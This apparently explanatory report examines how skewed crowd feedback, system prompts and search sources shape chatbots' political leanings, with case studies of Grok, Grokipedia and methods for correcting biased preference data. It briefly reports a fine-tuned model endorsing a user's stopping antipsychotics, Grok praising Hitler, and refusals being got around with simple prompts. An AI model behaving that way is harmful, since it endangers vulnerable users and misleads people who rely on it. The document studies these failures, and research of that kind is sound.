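A developer who asks users for examples can check whether each one is true, but checking doesn't correct for which true statements users chose to submit. Suppose 500 true statements favor answer X to the question about the disputed tax and 500 favor Y. Two hundred users each submit one statement that supports their own view. If 75 percent of them prefer X, the developer receives 150 statements for X and 50 for Y. A fact-checker would approve all 200, and the model would still learn from a set that favors X three to one. The same problem would affect xAI's request for "divisive facts" from users of the social network X, however carefully the company checked the replies.

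Graham and colleagues came closest to testing this when they fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on 50 answers promoting dietary supplements. Every claim had research behind it and every dose was within the range used in studies, but the answers emphasized whatever would help sell the product. After fine-tuning, the model was less likely to challenge users who described delusions or dangerous plans. Its score for pushing back fell from 0.74 to 0.59 on a scale from 0 to 1, and it approved of one user's decision to stop taking antipsychotic medication.

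The pushy sales style may have contributed as much as the choice of facts. Accurate answers about food safety, which a fact-checker would have no reason to reject, lowered the score to 0.58 when written in the style of a wellness magazine and raised it to 0.82 when written in a scientific style.

The slant can also be unintentional. Another dataset contained 50 answers about hiring, office attendance and other workplace matters, written in the style of a consultant who stresses fairness to disadvantaged groups. It moved GPT-4.1 left by an average of 0.15 on the ten unrelated topics, nearly as much as the left-leaning economics answers did.

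These experiments differ from a real request to users in ways that could make the effect smaller or larger. A language model wrote the training answers, so each set had a consistent voice and outlook, whereas hundreds of contributors would vary in style and sometimes disagree. Graham and colleagues diluted one-sided answers with neutral ones but never mixed left-leaning and right-leaning answers in a ratio such as three to one. Their economics answers also include judgments about what governments should do, which might influence a model more than facts alone. The researchers kept those answers dry and measured, though, and people who volunteer material on a subject they care about may be less restrained.

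## Grok and the users of X

Elon Musk, who owns both X and xAI, made the request for "divisive facts". It is an unusually public case of a developer asking a social network's users for training material. xAI was changing other things about Grok at the same time, so it is hard to tell what effect the users had.

### The request

Grok answers questions in its own app and in public replies on X, where people tag it to ask whether a post is true. In June 2025, a user complained that Grok was too progressive because it had said that right-wing violence in America tended "to be more deadly", a claim that several studies support. Musk accused Grok of "parroting legacy media" and promised to fix it, according to The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok’s answers*. He then announced a plan for the next version of Grok to "rewrite the entire corpus of human knowledge" and to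 retrain on the result, according to Axios' *Elon Musk wants to put his thumb on the AI scale*.

On June 21, Musk asked X users to post divisive facts for Grok's training, which he defined as things that are "politically incorrect, but nonetheless factually true". Social Media Today reported over 100,000 replies. That figure is only a rough guide, since the same article wrongly described the request as a call for facts to remove from Grok.

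Some of the replies were false. In *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?*, an article for the fact-checking site PolitiFact, Czopek (2025) found replies claiming that secondhand smoke isn't real, that Michelle Obama is a man and that COVID-19 vaccines caused millions of unexplained deaths. Axios found replies denying the Holocaust. Both outlets picked out examples rather than checking a random sample, so the share of false replies is unknown.

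xAI doesn't appear to have said which replies it used, or whether it used any. A representative didn't immediately respond to Axios in June, and the company didn't answer PolitiFact's questions about hate speech in July. It released Grok 4 on July 9, just 18 days after the request. That was probably too soon for the rewriting and retraining that Musk had described, but it left time to fine-tune a model on a selection of the replies.

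### Who would have replied

Törnberg's survey analysis found that X's American users leaned slightly Democratic in 2024, while political posting leaned modestly Republican. The most active raters in Community Notes lean Republican too. To answer Musk, people had to see his post, which was more likely if they followed him or often read similar accounts. They also had to care what Grok says about divisive subjects and be willing to write a controversial statement in public. All of this suggests that those who answered were to the right of X's users as a whole, but no survey of them seems to exist.

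Meng's identity shows how little selection could produce a large skew. X had about 600 million monthly users at the time, according to Social Media Today, so at most about one user in 6,000 replied, even if each reply came from a different person. On a question that divides X's users evenly, a correlation of 0.005 between replying and holding one of the two views would make that view's share 19 percentage points higher among repliers than among all users. Meng estimated a correlation of about the same size for Trump supporters in the 2016 election survey.

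The wording of the request also influenced what people submitted. People usually call a statement politically incorrect when it offends liberal norms, so a Democrat who answered sincerely might well have submitted a fact that Republicans like to cite. Even a representative group of users could therefore have submitted slanted examples. Fact-checking wouldn't have removed that slant, and ideological generalisation could have spread it to other subjects.

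### Other explanations for Grok's politics

X's users can also influence Grok without answering a request. Czopek quotes Alex Mahadevan of the Poynter Institute, which owns PolitiFact, as saying that xAI trained Grok partly on X posts. Grok can also search X while answering, so a post can affect its answers without being in its training data. People who tag Grok in public choose the questions, sometimes hoping to provoke an offensive reply.

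Other influences come from xAI. The company pays people, whom it calls tutors, to help train Grok, and the guidelines they follow could move it in a direction that neither they nor X's users would have chosen. OpenAI's researchers suspected a similar effect when InstructGPT learned to hedge. Like any developer, xAI also decides which texts to train on and which answers to reward. Musk, as the owner, can intervene in any of these decisions, so his influence is better treated as a possible reason for them than as a separate cause.

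The system prompt is the quickest of these to change. In February 2025, Grok's prompt included an instruction to ignore sources saying that Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. An xAI engineer blamed an employee and said the company had reversed the change. In May, Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa when people asked about baseball or taxes. xAI attributed this to an unauthorized change to the prompt and promised to publish its prompts from then on.

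Around July 6, xAI added an instruction to Grok's prompt to assume that "subjective viewpoints sourced from the media are biased". *Users accuse Elon Musk's Grok of a rightward tilt* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025) reports that xAI also told Grok not to avoid politically incorrect views as long as it could substantiate them. On July 8, Grok praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". xAI apologized and temporarily withdrew the instruction.

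Musk said Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts". The exchange in which Grok named Hitler partly supports this, because a user had invited it to pick someone from the last century to handle what the user called a "problem". But Grok's own prompt had changed only two days earlier, and Musk's explanation doesn't rule out that the new instruction made Grok easier to provoke.

### Replaying the old prompts

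The New York Times tested Grok's system prompts separately from everything else. Its reporters asked Grok 41 political questions from NORC, a survey organization at the University of Chicago, using system prompts that xAI had used on different dates. They did this through Grok's API, which lets software developers send requests directly to the model.

A chatbot's answer depends on the question, any accompanying instructions and search results, and the model's weights, which are numbers set during training. If the weights, questions and search settings stay the same while the prompt changes, a consistent change in the answers must come from the prompt rather than from anything X's users did in the meantime. The comparison is less reliable if the reporters used Grok 3 for some dates and Grok 4 for others, and they would need to ask each question several times to rule out random variation between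 answers.

One question was whether the left or the right had been more violent since 2016. Grok declined to answer "without neutral statistics" with the May 16 prompt, but with the July 6 prompt it replied that data suggested the left was associated with more violent incidents.

By July 11, more than half of the answers had moved to the right, especially those about government and the economy. About a third had moved to the left, mostly on social issues such as abortion and discrimination, according to a Times passage that FlowingData quotes. The counts alone are weak evidence of an overall shift. If 21 answers moved right and 14 moved left, the smallest split that fits this description, 35 coin tosses would produce a gap at least that wide about three times in ten. The division by subject is better evidence of a real change, because random variation wouldn't be expected to move economic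 answers one way and social answers the other.

The Times also tested a business version of Grok that runs without these editorial instructions. Its answers to the same questions were much more neutral and resembled those of ChatGPT and Google's Gemini. The Decoder concludes that the public Grok's slant was a deliberate editorial choice. The test results suggest that neither X posts nor the divisive facts had given the model itself a strong lean to the right by July 2025.

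Training on X posts could have changed Grok's politics even if Grok looks neutral. Chatbots tend to start out left of center, so the posts could have moved it from the left toward the middle. Detecting that would require a version of Grok trained without the posts. The prompt could also have increased the influence of X's users, because a chatbot told to distrust the news media may rely more on the posts it finds.

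### Still left of center in 2026

Later tests also cast doubt on the idea that X had turned Grok into a conservative model. Free Systems' *AI's Political Architecture* describes research in which Americans rated Grok's answers to contentious political questions as the most left-wing among the major models released by late summer 2025. In that research, according to Stanford Graduate School of Business, more than 10,000 people rated the slant of answers that 24 models from eight companies gave to 30 questions. On 18 of the questions, both Republicans and Democrats perceived nearly all the models as leaning left.

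xAI kept trying to distinguish Grok from its rivals. When a test version of Grok 4.20 came out, Musk and X promoted it as the least "politically correct" platform, as Fox News reported. In June 2026, the Washington Post put political questions to six chatbots and checked whether each answer made arguments from the left, from the right or from both. The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions* gives the results.

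| Model | Answers with only left-leaning arguments |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 (OpenAI) | 80% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 70% |
| Arya (Gab) | 50% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 (Anthropic) | 43% |
| Grok 4.3 (xAI) | 40% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google) | 7% |

Grok gave more right-leaning answers than any other model in the test, but more of its answers contained only left-leaning arguments than only right-leaning ones. The Decoder suggests that xAI trained Grok on much the same data as its rivals, or even on their outputs. The result for Gab's model, Arya, fits that explanation. Gab, a social network popular with the American right, says it built Arya on "Christian values and conservative principles", yet Arya made left-leaning arguments 12 times as often as right-leaning ones.

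On trans rights, Grok made only right-leaning arguments. The Decoder notes that this matches Musk's public position and takes it as a sign of deliberate intervention. Deliberate intervention is plausible, but many active X users presumably hold the same view, so training on their posts could also have produced these arguments.

### Choosing candidates in the 2026 elections

Grok looked far more partisan when researchers made it choose between candidates. Convovo, a research studio led by Cornell University professor Tapan Parikh, tested Grok 4.7 and OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol on October 21, 2026, shortly before the American midterm elections. It asked both models whom to vote for in each of 479 races and told them to name one candidate without hedging. The prompt identified the race but not the candidates, and both models could search the web.

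The studio Convovo asked each model about each race three times, so each model gave 1,437 answers. *AI也有政黨傾向？* ("Does AI have party leanings too?") (林, 2026), a Chinese-language news report, uses Convovo's published data.

| Answer | Grok 4.7 | GPT-6.1 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| Republican | 952 | 29 |
| Democrat | 86 | 1,082 |
| Declined | 375 | 313 |
| Other | 24 | 13 |

Grok recommended a Republican in 66 percent of all its answers, and GPT recommended a Democrat in 75 percent. The figures reported in headlines, 92 percent for Grok and 97 percent for GPT, are higher because they leave out refusals and other candidates.

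Neither model simply picked the likely winner. According to Bot Mutiny's *Grok, GPT Midterm Picks Split by Party, Study Finds* (2026), which summarizes TechCrunch's reporting on the study, GPT picked the Democrat in 57 of 67 heavily Republican districts, and Grok picked the Republican in 47 of 72 heavily Democratic ones. Grok was more likely to recommend a Democrat when the Republican faced a controversy such as accusations of sexual harassment.

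### What Grok read before choosing

Grok searched for candidates' views on immigration, taxes, crime and energy, while GPT was more likely to search for their views on health care and abortion. Grok usually looked up both candidates, but GPT searched more often for the Democrat and sometimes didn't look up the Republican.

Grok's search results included X in 41 percent of answers, a conservative Christian voter guide in 39 percent and the website of Turning Point Action, a conservative campaign group, in 23 percent. Grok also used nonpartisan sites such as Ballotpedia. GPT relied heavily on Wikipedia, the Associated Press, Axios and Reddit, and OpenAI has content deals with the last three.

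The 41 percent figure is the most direct evidence that material from X reaches Grok when it answers political questions. But a page on X may belong to a candidate, a party or a newspaper rather than an ordinary user, and it can appear in the results without changing the recommendation. To measure the effect of X, someone would have to repeat the test with X removed from the results.

At TechCrunch's request, Parikh reran 30 races without web search and gave the models the candidates' names. GPT picked the Democrat in 24 races and the Republican in one, and declined to choose in five. Grok declined in 27 and picked the Democrat in the other three. In a later run of all 479 races with search off and the candidates listed, Grok declined all three times in 441 races (92 percent), and GPT did so in 43 (9 percent).

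Parikh concluded that GPT's preference is already in its weights, while Grok's depends on the terms it searches for and the sources it finds, as Begeek's *Une étude pointe les biais électoraux du chatbot d’Elon Musk* (2026) also reports. The evidence about GPT is fairly strong, because GPT kept choosing Democrats when it had no sources to read. The evidence about Grok is weaker, because a refusal to answer doesn't show that Grok has no preference, just as a buyer's silence on eBay didn't show that the buyer was satisfied. The rerun also changed two things at once, by removing search and adding the candidates' names and parties.

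Even if Grok needs search results to reach a choice, something determines what it searches for. Parikh suspects that both models searched for reasons to justify an existing lean. If that is right, Grok's sources are partly a result of its lean as well as a cause of it.

Hidden instructions are another possibility. Every request to Grok included about 1,240 extra tokens (words or pieces of words) that the researchers hadn't written and couldn't see or remove. The extra text might contain instructions on how to treat politics, or just a description of Grok's search tool. Unlike the Times reporters, who knew which prompts they were replaying, Convovo couldn't hold Grok's instructions constant.

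OpenAI objected that the study had tested a developer interface with a prompt that explicitly demanded a recommendation, which isn't how people experience ChatGPT. The consumer apps for both models had refused to answer the same question. Parikh later got around the refusals with simple prompts and received recommendations that largely matched the earlier ones. OpenAI's objection is a good reason not to treat 97 percent as what voters see. It is a weaker defense of the model, because a refusal can hide a lean that still affects other answers, such as which issues in an election matter most.

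Grok used different sources when asked a less forceful question. In *Inside AI's election news diet*, Miyazaki and Thompson (2026) asked five AI models a simple, open-ended question about each of the 35 Senate races for 18 days before the election. Grok searched for the candidates, the issues and how to vote, and it used the New York Times more than any other news outlet. So Grok doesn't always rely mainly on conservative sources when it searches for political information. Demanding a single name may have changed what Grok searched for, although the two studies also covered different races.

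### Grokipedia

xAI also uses Grok to write Grokipedia, an online encyclopedia that it launched in October 2025 as a less biased alternative to Wikipedia. Koch and Posztos (2026), in *Grokipedia stretches the US political spectrum*, compared the two sites' biographies of 1,614 American politicians. They used a classifier, a program that estimates from each sentence how likely its author is to support conservatives and how likely to support liberals:

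lean = average probability of supporting conservatives − average probability of supporting liberals

For example, Wikipedia and Grokipedia both report that Governor Mike DeWine of Ohio signed a law in 2019 banning abortion once doctors can detect a fetal heartbeat. Grokipedia's sentence begins by calling him "a longstanding pro-life advocate". The classifier estimates the probability that the writer supports conservatives at near 0% for Wikipedia's sentence and near 100% for Grokipedia's.

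In February 2026, when the sample was smaller, 89 percent of Republicans' biographies leaned further right on Grokipedia than on Wikipedia, by an average of 0.126. Democrats' biographies hardly differed on average (0.001). The averages were almost the same when Koch and Posztos checked the same people's biographies again in November, even though xAI had apparently rewritten part of the site in March.

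For the 1,022 politicians who had served in Congress, the researchers could also use a standard measure of ideology based on voting records, which is negative for liberals and positive for conservatives. The typical difference between the two encyclopedias was

shift = 0.067 + 0.227 × ideology

A conservative with a score of 0.5 moves right by 0.18, and a liberal with a score of −0.5 moves left by 0.05. Koch and Posztos conclude that Grokipedia stretches the political spectrum instead of favoring a party. But a politician with a score of zero also moves right, by 0.067, and pure stretching around the center would leave them in place. Only those more liberal than about −0.30 typically move left. Grokipedia seems to stretch the spectrum somewhat and also shift it somewhat to the right, at least if zero on the voting scale is a fair midpoint.

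A right-leaning crowd doesn't seem to have caused the stretching. Training on conservative posts might explain why Republicans' biographies moved right, but it is hard to see why it would move the most liberal politicians' biographies left. Koch and Posztos suggest that the model may write about each politician in the voice of that politician's supporters. User edits are unlikely to explain the November results, because Grokipedia had stopped reviewing edits around April.

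To look for signs of Musk's influence, the researchers also compared 27 Republicans in races where his political action committee had spent at least $100,000 with 31 in similarly contested races where it hadn't. The first group's biographies moved right by 0.172 and the second group's by 0.156, a difference well within the margin of error. This is evidence against favors for particular candidates, but it provides little evidence about whether Musk shaped the encyclopedia's treatment of politics in general.

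The study's main weakness is that the classifier can't reliably distinguish taking a side from describing someone who has taken one. Calling DeWine a longstanding opponent of abortion may be accurate as well as sympathetic. Koch and Posztos also didn't have another company's model write the same biographies, so they can't tell whether the stretching is specific to Grok.

Vlahos, Bied and De Bie (2026), in *Grokipedia vs Wikipedia*, asked four AI models to judge 1,394 pairs of articles about members of governments around the world. The models rated 39 percent of Grokipedia's articles as biased, compared with 30 percent of Wikipedia's. Grokipedia was especially favorable to politicians on the economic right and less favorable to socially liberal ones. Grok 4, one of the four models, also found Grokipedia less neutral than Wikipedia, though by a smaller margin than the others. This makes it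 more likely that some of the slant comes from how xAI had Grok write the encyclopedia, although a model that can recognize slant in an article doesn't necessarily avoid it when writing one.

### How much is due to X's users?

The best-supported cause of Grok's shift to the right in July 2025 is the system prompt, which xAI wrote. Complaints from users may have encouraged xAI to change it, but Musk decided which ones to take up. By 2026, the most likely way for X's users to affect Grok's political answers was through live search. The divisive facts are the least certain cause, because there is no public evidence that xAI trained on them.

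xAI could settle part of this by disclosing a few things. For the divisive facts, the useful details are how many replies it kept, how it chose them, at what stage of training it used them and how much weight they had. For ordinary posts, they are the share of the training data that came from X and whether xAI favored popular posts or particular accounts. The tutors' guidelines and the hidden text that accompanies API requests would help too. Even full disclosure would show only what went into Grok, though, and measuring the effect of each ingredient would take experiments that change one at a time.

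| What to change | What to keep the same | What the difference would measure |
|---|---|---|
| The system prompt | Model, questions and search results | xAI's instructions |
| Search results with or without posts from X | Model, prompt and questions | X posts found by live search |
| Training with or without X posts | All other data and training | X posts in the training data |
| Replies to Musk, or answers to the same request from randomly chosen X users | Number of examples and training method | Who chose to reply |
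| A request for "politically incorrect" facts, or for important facts of any kind | The group of people asked | The wording of the request |
| The tutors' guidelines | The tutors and the answers they rate | xAI's policy for its tutors |

Outsiders could run a version of the search experiment by giving Grok and GPT the same fixed set of pages about each race. If Grok still favored Republicans when given the pages GPT had found, its sources couldn't fully explain the lean. The hidden text might still account for what remained.

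Only xAI can retrain Grok without X posts, but the replies to Musk's request were public. Researchers with access to them could fine-tune one copy of a model with downloadable weights on the true replies and another on facts from a random sample of X users. Comparing the copies would show how much the replies can slant a model, though not whether xAI ever used them.

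## Attempts to correct the skew: representative samples, reweighting and bias-adjusted training

A developer that wants feedback from more than its keenest users can recruit a representative sample of raters, as pollsters do. It can also keep the volunteers and correct for the skew afterward by reweighting their votes or changing how the model learns from them.

### Recruiting a broader group

For *The PRISM Alignment Project*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) paid 1,500 English speakers born in 75 countries to chat with 21 language models and score the answers. The conversations covered ordinary requests, values and controversial subjects. Every score is linked to a profile of the person who gave it, which most preference datasets lack. The 1,500 participants include two smaller samples that match the British and American censuses.

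The researchers used the scores to test whether it matters who takes part. They let one group pick its favorite model, imposed that model on everyone else, and estimated how well it suited them. Larger and more representative groups made choices that served the population better, especially its minorities. The groups only chose between finished models, and the researchers didn't train a new one.

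Kirk and colleagues don't claim that the national samples are fully representative, because the samples are small and come from a pool of online workers. A quota can supply the right number of women over 65, but only from among those who do paid tasks online.

In *Collective Constitutional AI*, Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024) asked members of the public to write a model's rules instead of rating its answers. Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a research organization, recruited 1,002 American adults, chosen to match the population by age, gender, income and region. They couldn't balance the sample by race because the survey company didn't track it. They also screened out people who knew nothing about generative AI, because such people's answers had caused problems in a pilot. In March 2023, 58 percent of Americans had heard of or used ChatGPT, so the screening may have excluded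 a sizable part of the public.

Participants proposed rules and voted on one another's proposals using Polis, an online deliberation tool. After the researchers removed duplicates and unusable entries, 275 statements remained. Polis sorted the voters into two opinion groups according to how they had voted, and the researchers scored each statement:

consensus = share of group 1 that agrees × share of group 2 that agrees

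The cutoff was about 0.72, which requires roughly 85 percent agreement in both groups. As with the bridging algorithm in Community Notes, a large group can't get a rule adopted alone. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) nevertheless describes the process as a kind of majority rule. That is partly fair, because a minority too small or scattered to form its own opinion group has no veto. A more serious limitation is that the formula drops contested questions. If groups A and B from the disputed tax example were the two opinion groups, a rule favoring answer X would score 0.24 (0.8 × 0.3) and one favoring Y would score 0.14. The finished rules would therefore not mention the tax, and the model's answer would depend on the rest of its training.

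The researchers then trained two models that differed only in their rules, one using the public's and the other Anthropic's own. In this kind of training, called Constitutional AI, a language model judges which of two answers better fits a rule, and its judgments replace some of the human votes. The two sets of rules overlapped by about half, but the public's put more emphasis on objectivity and on accessibility for people with disabilities. The model trained on the public's rules showed less social bias than the other in all nine categories of a standard test and did equally well at mathematics and general knowledge.

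Although a representative sample had replaced half of the rules, the model's political lean didn't change. On OpinionQA, a test built from Pew surveys, the public's model was 2 to 3 points further from every political group than the other model, probably because it declined to answer more often. Its distance from conservatives relative to liberals was about the same. Both models had the same original training text and human votes on helpfulness, so any lean from those sources would have remained.

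### Public input on OpenAI's rules

OpenAI tried something similar with its Model Spec, the document that describes how its models should behave. *Collective alignment* (2025) reports on about 1,000 people in 19 countries. All of them could read English, and a third were in the United States. Each person ranked four possible answers to between 5 and 20 prompts on sensitive subjects. OpenAI had a version of GPT-5 rank the same answers according to the Model Spec, and people agreed with its rankings about 80 percent of the time. Most of the disagreements were over political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

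OpenAI turned these disagreements into proposed changes, then reviewed them internally. *Enterprise AI Analysis* (2025), a summary by the consultancy OwnYourAI, lists some of the outcomes. OpenAI clarified that its models may write political content for a broad audience about any topic, politician or party. Many participants also wanted the models to tailor political content to particular audiences, but OpenAI refused because of the risk of mass targeting. It postponed a popular proposal to allow erotica for adults until it had better safeguards.

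These decisions may well have been sensible, since participants judged single answers and had no reason to think about what happens when a chatbot writes a million individually targeted messages. But the public's role was advisory, and OpenAI acknowledges that it didn't check the final proposals with the people whose rankings had inspired them.

A follow-up shows how disagreement can disappear when a company summarizes it. In *CoVal*, Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues (2026) released about 15,000 criteria that the same participants had written and rated for judging answers to 986 prompts. They also released a condensed version with up to four highly rated, compatible criteria per prompt. For a question about the economics of polygyny in rural Senegal, the full list includes both a request for Islamic context and a request to leave out religious commentary unless the user asks for it, but the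 condensed list includes neither.

The researchers tested both versions on new answers ranked by 982 people. The full list matched the crowd's combined ranking on 75 percent of comparisons, and the condensed list matched it on 76 percent, so condensing the criteria didn't reduce agreement with the crowd. But combining rankings averages away minority views, so this test can't show whether the criteria still represent them. Hitzig and colleagues acknowledge that the condensed version often reflects the dominant perspectives among their participants.

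### When all the answers are alike

Even a perfectly representative group of people can choose only between the answers they see. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) showed how much this matters. For the study, the polling company YouGov recruited 15,000 people in nationally representative samples from the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Participants read everyday prompts and chose between answers that the researchers had selected to express different values, such as a religious and a secular reply to someone who is grieving.

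People's choices varied widely within every country. The researchers then gave the same prompts to 21 language models, whose English answers were nearly all secular and focused on self-expression. The models' answers matched only 41 percent of people's preferences. When the researchers drew four answers from one model, as a developer might when collecting answers for raters to compare, 60 to 80 percent of the sets contained no answer expressing traditional values or no answer emphasizing economic and physical security. If all four answers are secular, recruiting more religious raters or giving their votes more weight wouldn't help, because they could only vote for the least bad answer.

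To get more varied answers, the researchers asked a model to "Generate four responses that represent diverse values" in a single reply. The share of sets with at least one traditional answer rose from 15 to 60 percent. They then trained models to favor particular values, using an AI judge in place of the raters. Models trained on ordinary sets of answers beat the originals about half the time, as expected by chance, while those trained on the more varied sets won 70 to 90 percent of the time.

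Meta used this method to build Community Alignment, a public dataset of 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 paid annotators in the same five countries. Two-thirds of the comparisons are in languages other than English. At least ten people judged each of 2,582 prompts, so researchers can see how opinion divides on a question. The full pool isn't representative, but Zhang and colleagues balanced subsets of it, totaling 2,215 people, by age, gender and ethnicity. They avoided calling even these subsets representative because they were balanced on fewer traits than the YouGov samples.

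### Reweighting the votes

Post-stratification keeps the ratings a developer already has and reweights them, so that each group counts in proportion to its share of the target population:

weight = group's share of the population / group's share of the raters

In the example of the disputed tax, group A makes up half the country and 90 percent of the raters. Each of its votes gets a weight of 0.5/0.9, or about 0.56. Each vote from group B gets 0.5/0.1, or 5. Measured support for X becomes 0.5 × 80 + 0.5 × 30, or 55 percent, the correct figure. To train on reweighted votes, a developer multiplies each vote's contribution to the training loss by its weight.

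Each B vote now counts nine times as much as an A vote, so an odd or careless B rater distorts the result nine times as much. A standard formula for the loss of precision divides the square of the summed weights by the sum of the squared weights. By this formula, the 800,000 votes are only as precise as 288,000 equally weighted ones. This hardly matters with so many votes, but a dataset of 1,000 raters with the same split would rely on just 100 people to represent half the country.

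The best-known success used a poll on Microsoft's Xbox game console, which users could answer in the 45 days before the 2012 American presidential election. Wang, Rothschild and colleagues analyzed it in *Forecasting elections with non-representative polls* (2015). Of the roughly 346,000 people who took part, 93 percent were men, compared with 47 percent of voters, and 65 percent were under 30, compared with 19 percent of voters. To correct for sex alone, each woman would have to count about 15 times as much as each man.

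The researchers divided respondents by sex, race, age, education, state, party, ideology and 2008 vote. This produced 176,256 possible combinations, with an average of about two respondents each. Many combinations had no respondents, so simple weights wouldn't work. They instead used a multilevel regression, which estimates support in a sparse group partly from similar groups. The estimate for older women in Ohio, for example, also draws on responses from older women elsewhere and from other Ohioans. The researchers then weighted the estimates by each group's share of the electorate, taken from 2008 exit polls. The day before the election, their estimate of Barack Obama's share of the two-party vote was within a percentage point of the result.

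For this to work, the poll had to record the traits related to both people's opinions and whether they took part. It recorded party and previous vote, which predict a person's next vote very well. Within each group, the people who answered also had to resemble those who didn't. A woman who had voted for Obama in 2008 and owned an Xbox probably voted much like other women who had voted for him.

Anonymous feedback on chatbots often meets neither condition. For example, compar:IA and LMArena publish votes with little or no information about who cast them. A company with user accounts may know users' countries and perhaps their ages, but it rarely knows how they vote in elections, and many would object if it tried to find out. Reweighting by the traits a company does know may not be enough, as the Census Bureau's vaccine survey showed.

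The second condition fails if the few members of a group who rate answers differ from the rest of the group in their preferences. Suppose the members of B who rate answers on this platform prefer X 60 percent of the time, while the rest of B prefer it 30 percent of the time. The unweighted figure would be 78 percent and the reweighted one 70 percent, still 15 points too high. Nobody could detect the problem from the votes alone. Choosing raters by quota relies on the same assumption, since it amounts to setting the weights in advance.

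A platform could ask a random sample of its users to rate answers and fill in a short, confidential survey. Comparing their ratings with the volunteers' would give a rough estimate of the skew, although some invited users would not respond.

### Estimating a bias that raters share

Some biases are shared by nearly everyone who rates, so no reweighting of the pool will remove them. Annotators often prefer longer answers, for instance, and DPO treats that preference as evidence that longer answers are better. Ferrara, Rumi and Bonchi (2026), in *BA-DPO*, propose a version of DPO that estimates the bias separately. The developer first names an attribute, such as length, and the method gives each annotator a number, θ, for how much they favor it:

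log odds of preferring answer 1 = reward gap + θ × attribute gap

The attribute gap is 1 if only answer 1 has the attribute, −1 if only answer 2 has it, and 0 if both or neither do. Training estimates θ and the chatbot's own probabilities together. If an annotator likes long answers, their vote for the longer answer affects the model less than usual, and their vote for the shorter one affects it more.

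Votes can be used to estimate how annotators differ from one another, but not how biased they are on average. If long answers win 73 percent of the time against otherwise equal short ones, the log odds are about 1. The same votes would result if length were worth 1 and nobody were biased, if length were worth nothing and everyone had a bias of 1, or if the truth were any mixture of the two. By default, the method treats the shared preference as bias and leaves the attribute about as common as it was before training. A developer can instead choose a target, such as an even split between two kinds of answer.

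The researchers first tested the method with biases they had planted. They signed each answer with a first name that suggested a man or a woman and a Black or a white person, and simulated 60 annotators who on average preferred women's names and Black names. They also used MultiPref, a public dataset with 227 real annotators who tended to prefer long answers. The table shows how likely the smaller of their two main models was to sign with each kind of name and how much longer its answers became.

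| Training | Woman's name | Black name | Added length (tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 50% | 52% | 0 |
| Ordinary DPO | 96% | 99% | 96 |
| Bias-adjusted, one θ for everyone | 55% | 61% | 53 |
| Bias-adjusted, separate θ for each annotator | 54% | 60% | 47 |
| Group-DRO, which protects the worst-served group | 93% | 94% | 101 |

Across both models, the adjustment removed 81 to 95 percent of the planted bias and about half of the added length. It removed less of the racial bias in the smaller model, where a third of the annotators leaned the other way. Their votes partly canceled out the majority's, so the method underestimated the bias. Ordinary DPO barely changed how often answers used headings, bullet points and similar formatting, so there was little to remove. The adjustment did make the model's implicit rewards less dependent on formatting.

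These results don't show that the method would remove a political slant. A program can count words, but measuring slant requires a classifier, which may itself be slanted. The method also corrects only the attributes it is given. When the researchers named just one of the two planted biases, the other remained. A political outlook covers many subjects, so a model trained to avoid slanted answers about taxes could still pick up the raters' views on crime.

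The missing average causes even more trouble on political questions. In the tax example, the raters' votes imply a reward gap of 1.10 in favor of X, while a representative pool would give 0.20. If a developer declared "favors X" as the attribute, the default setting would treat all 1.10 as bias and erase the country's real, slight preference for X along with the skew. To keep the 0.20, the developer would need to know that 55 percent of the country prefers X, which nobody can learn from the skewed votes. The default also preserves any lean the chatbot had before this stage of training.

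Ferrara and colleagues acknowledge that deciding what counts as bias is a moral choice. They say the natural next test would use a dataset with identified annotators and a social attribute, such as a persona or dialect.

### Protecting the worst-served group

Group-DRO, the last method in the table, gives extra weight during training to whichever group the model currently fits worst. It removed little of the planted bias toward women's names, because all three groups of simulated annotators shared that bias and shifting weight between them doesn't help. It did somewhat better on Black names, where one of the groups had the opposite bias. It was designed for problems like the disputed tax, where the groups disagree.

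In that example, the worst group's loss is lowest when the reward model predicts an even split between X and Y. The chatbot then continues to give each answer half the time, as it did before training. The next table compares this outcome with those from ordinary and reweighted votes at beta = 0.5. The last two columns show how often a member of each group would get the answer they prefer.

| Training | Chatbot gives X | Group A satisfied | Group B satisfied |
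|---|---|---|---|
| Votes as cast | 90% | 74% | 34% |
| Votes reweighted to match the country | 60% | 56% | 46% |
| Worst-served group protected | 50% | 50% | 50% |

Protecting the worst-served group raises B's satisfaction by 16 points and lowers A's by 24. Average satisfaction across the country falls from 54 to 50 percent, because X is the more popular answer and the skewed chatbot gives it most often. Someone who cares only about the average would prefer the skewed chatbot in this case, but not if the skew had made the less popular answer look like the majority's choice.

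This approach requires the developer to know each rater's group but not the size of the groups, so it is easier to use than post-stratification. It is harder to defend, because the chatbot would still give each answer half the time if B were 1 percent of the country instead of half. The result also depends on how the developer defines the groups, since dividing people by religion instead of party could change which group is worst served.

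Other methods try to discover the groups from the votes. EM-DPO, which Ferrara and colleagues tested, sorts annotators into types, trains a model for each type and then combines the models so that no type does too badly. In their experiment, it put 54 to 58 of the 60 annotators into a single type and missed the three groups they had created. It might have similar trouble with a pool in which nine in ten raters come from A.

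### Whose preferences should count?

Correcting the skew requires a target, which no dataset can supply. Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, argues that developers often don't make clear what role their annotators have. Annotators may be applying the designers' judgment to cases the designers don't have time for. They may be providing evidence about facts or about what a community thinks. Or they may have some authority to decide how the model behaves, because they represent the public.

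Which annotators a company should choose depends on their role. If they extend the designers' judgment, as InstructGPT's contractors did, they don't need to resemble the public, and the company can drop those who disagree with it. If they provide evidence, the choice depends on the question. For example, drug doses call for people who know about medicine, and judging what a community finds offensive calls for a cross-section of that community. If they have authority, they should be a random or representative sample, which Coyne compares to a "mini-legislature", and the company has to accept their decisions even when it disagrees. OpenAI's participants provided evidence but had no authority, since the company could and did overrule them.

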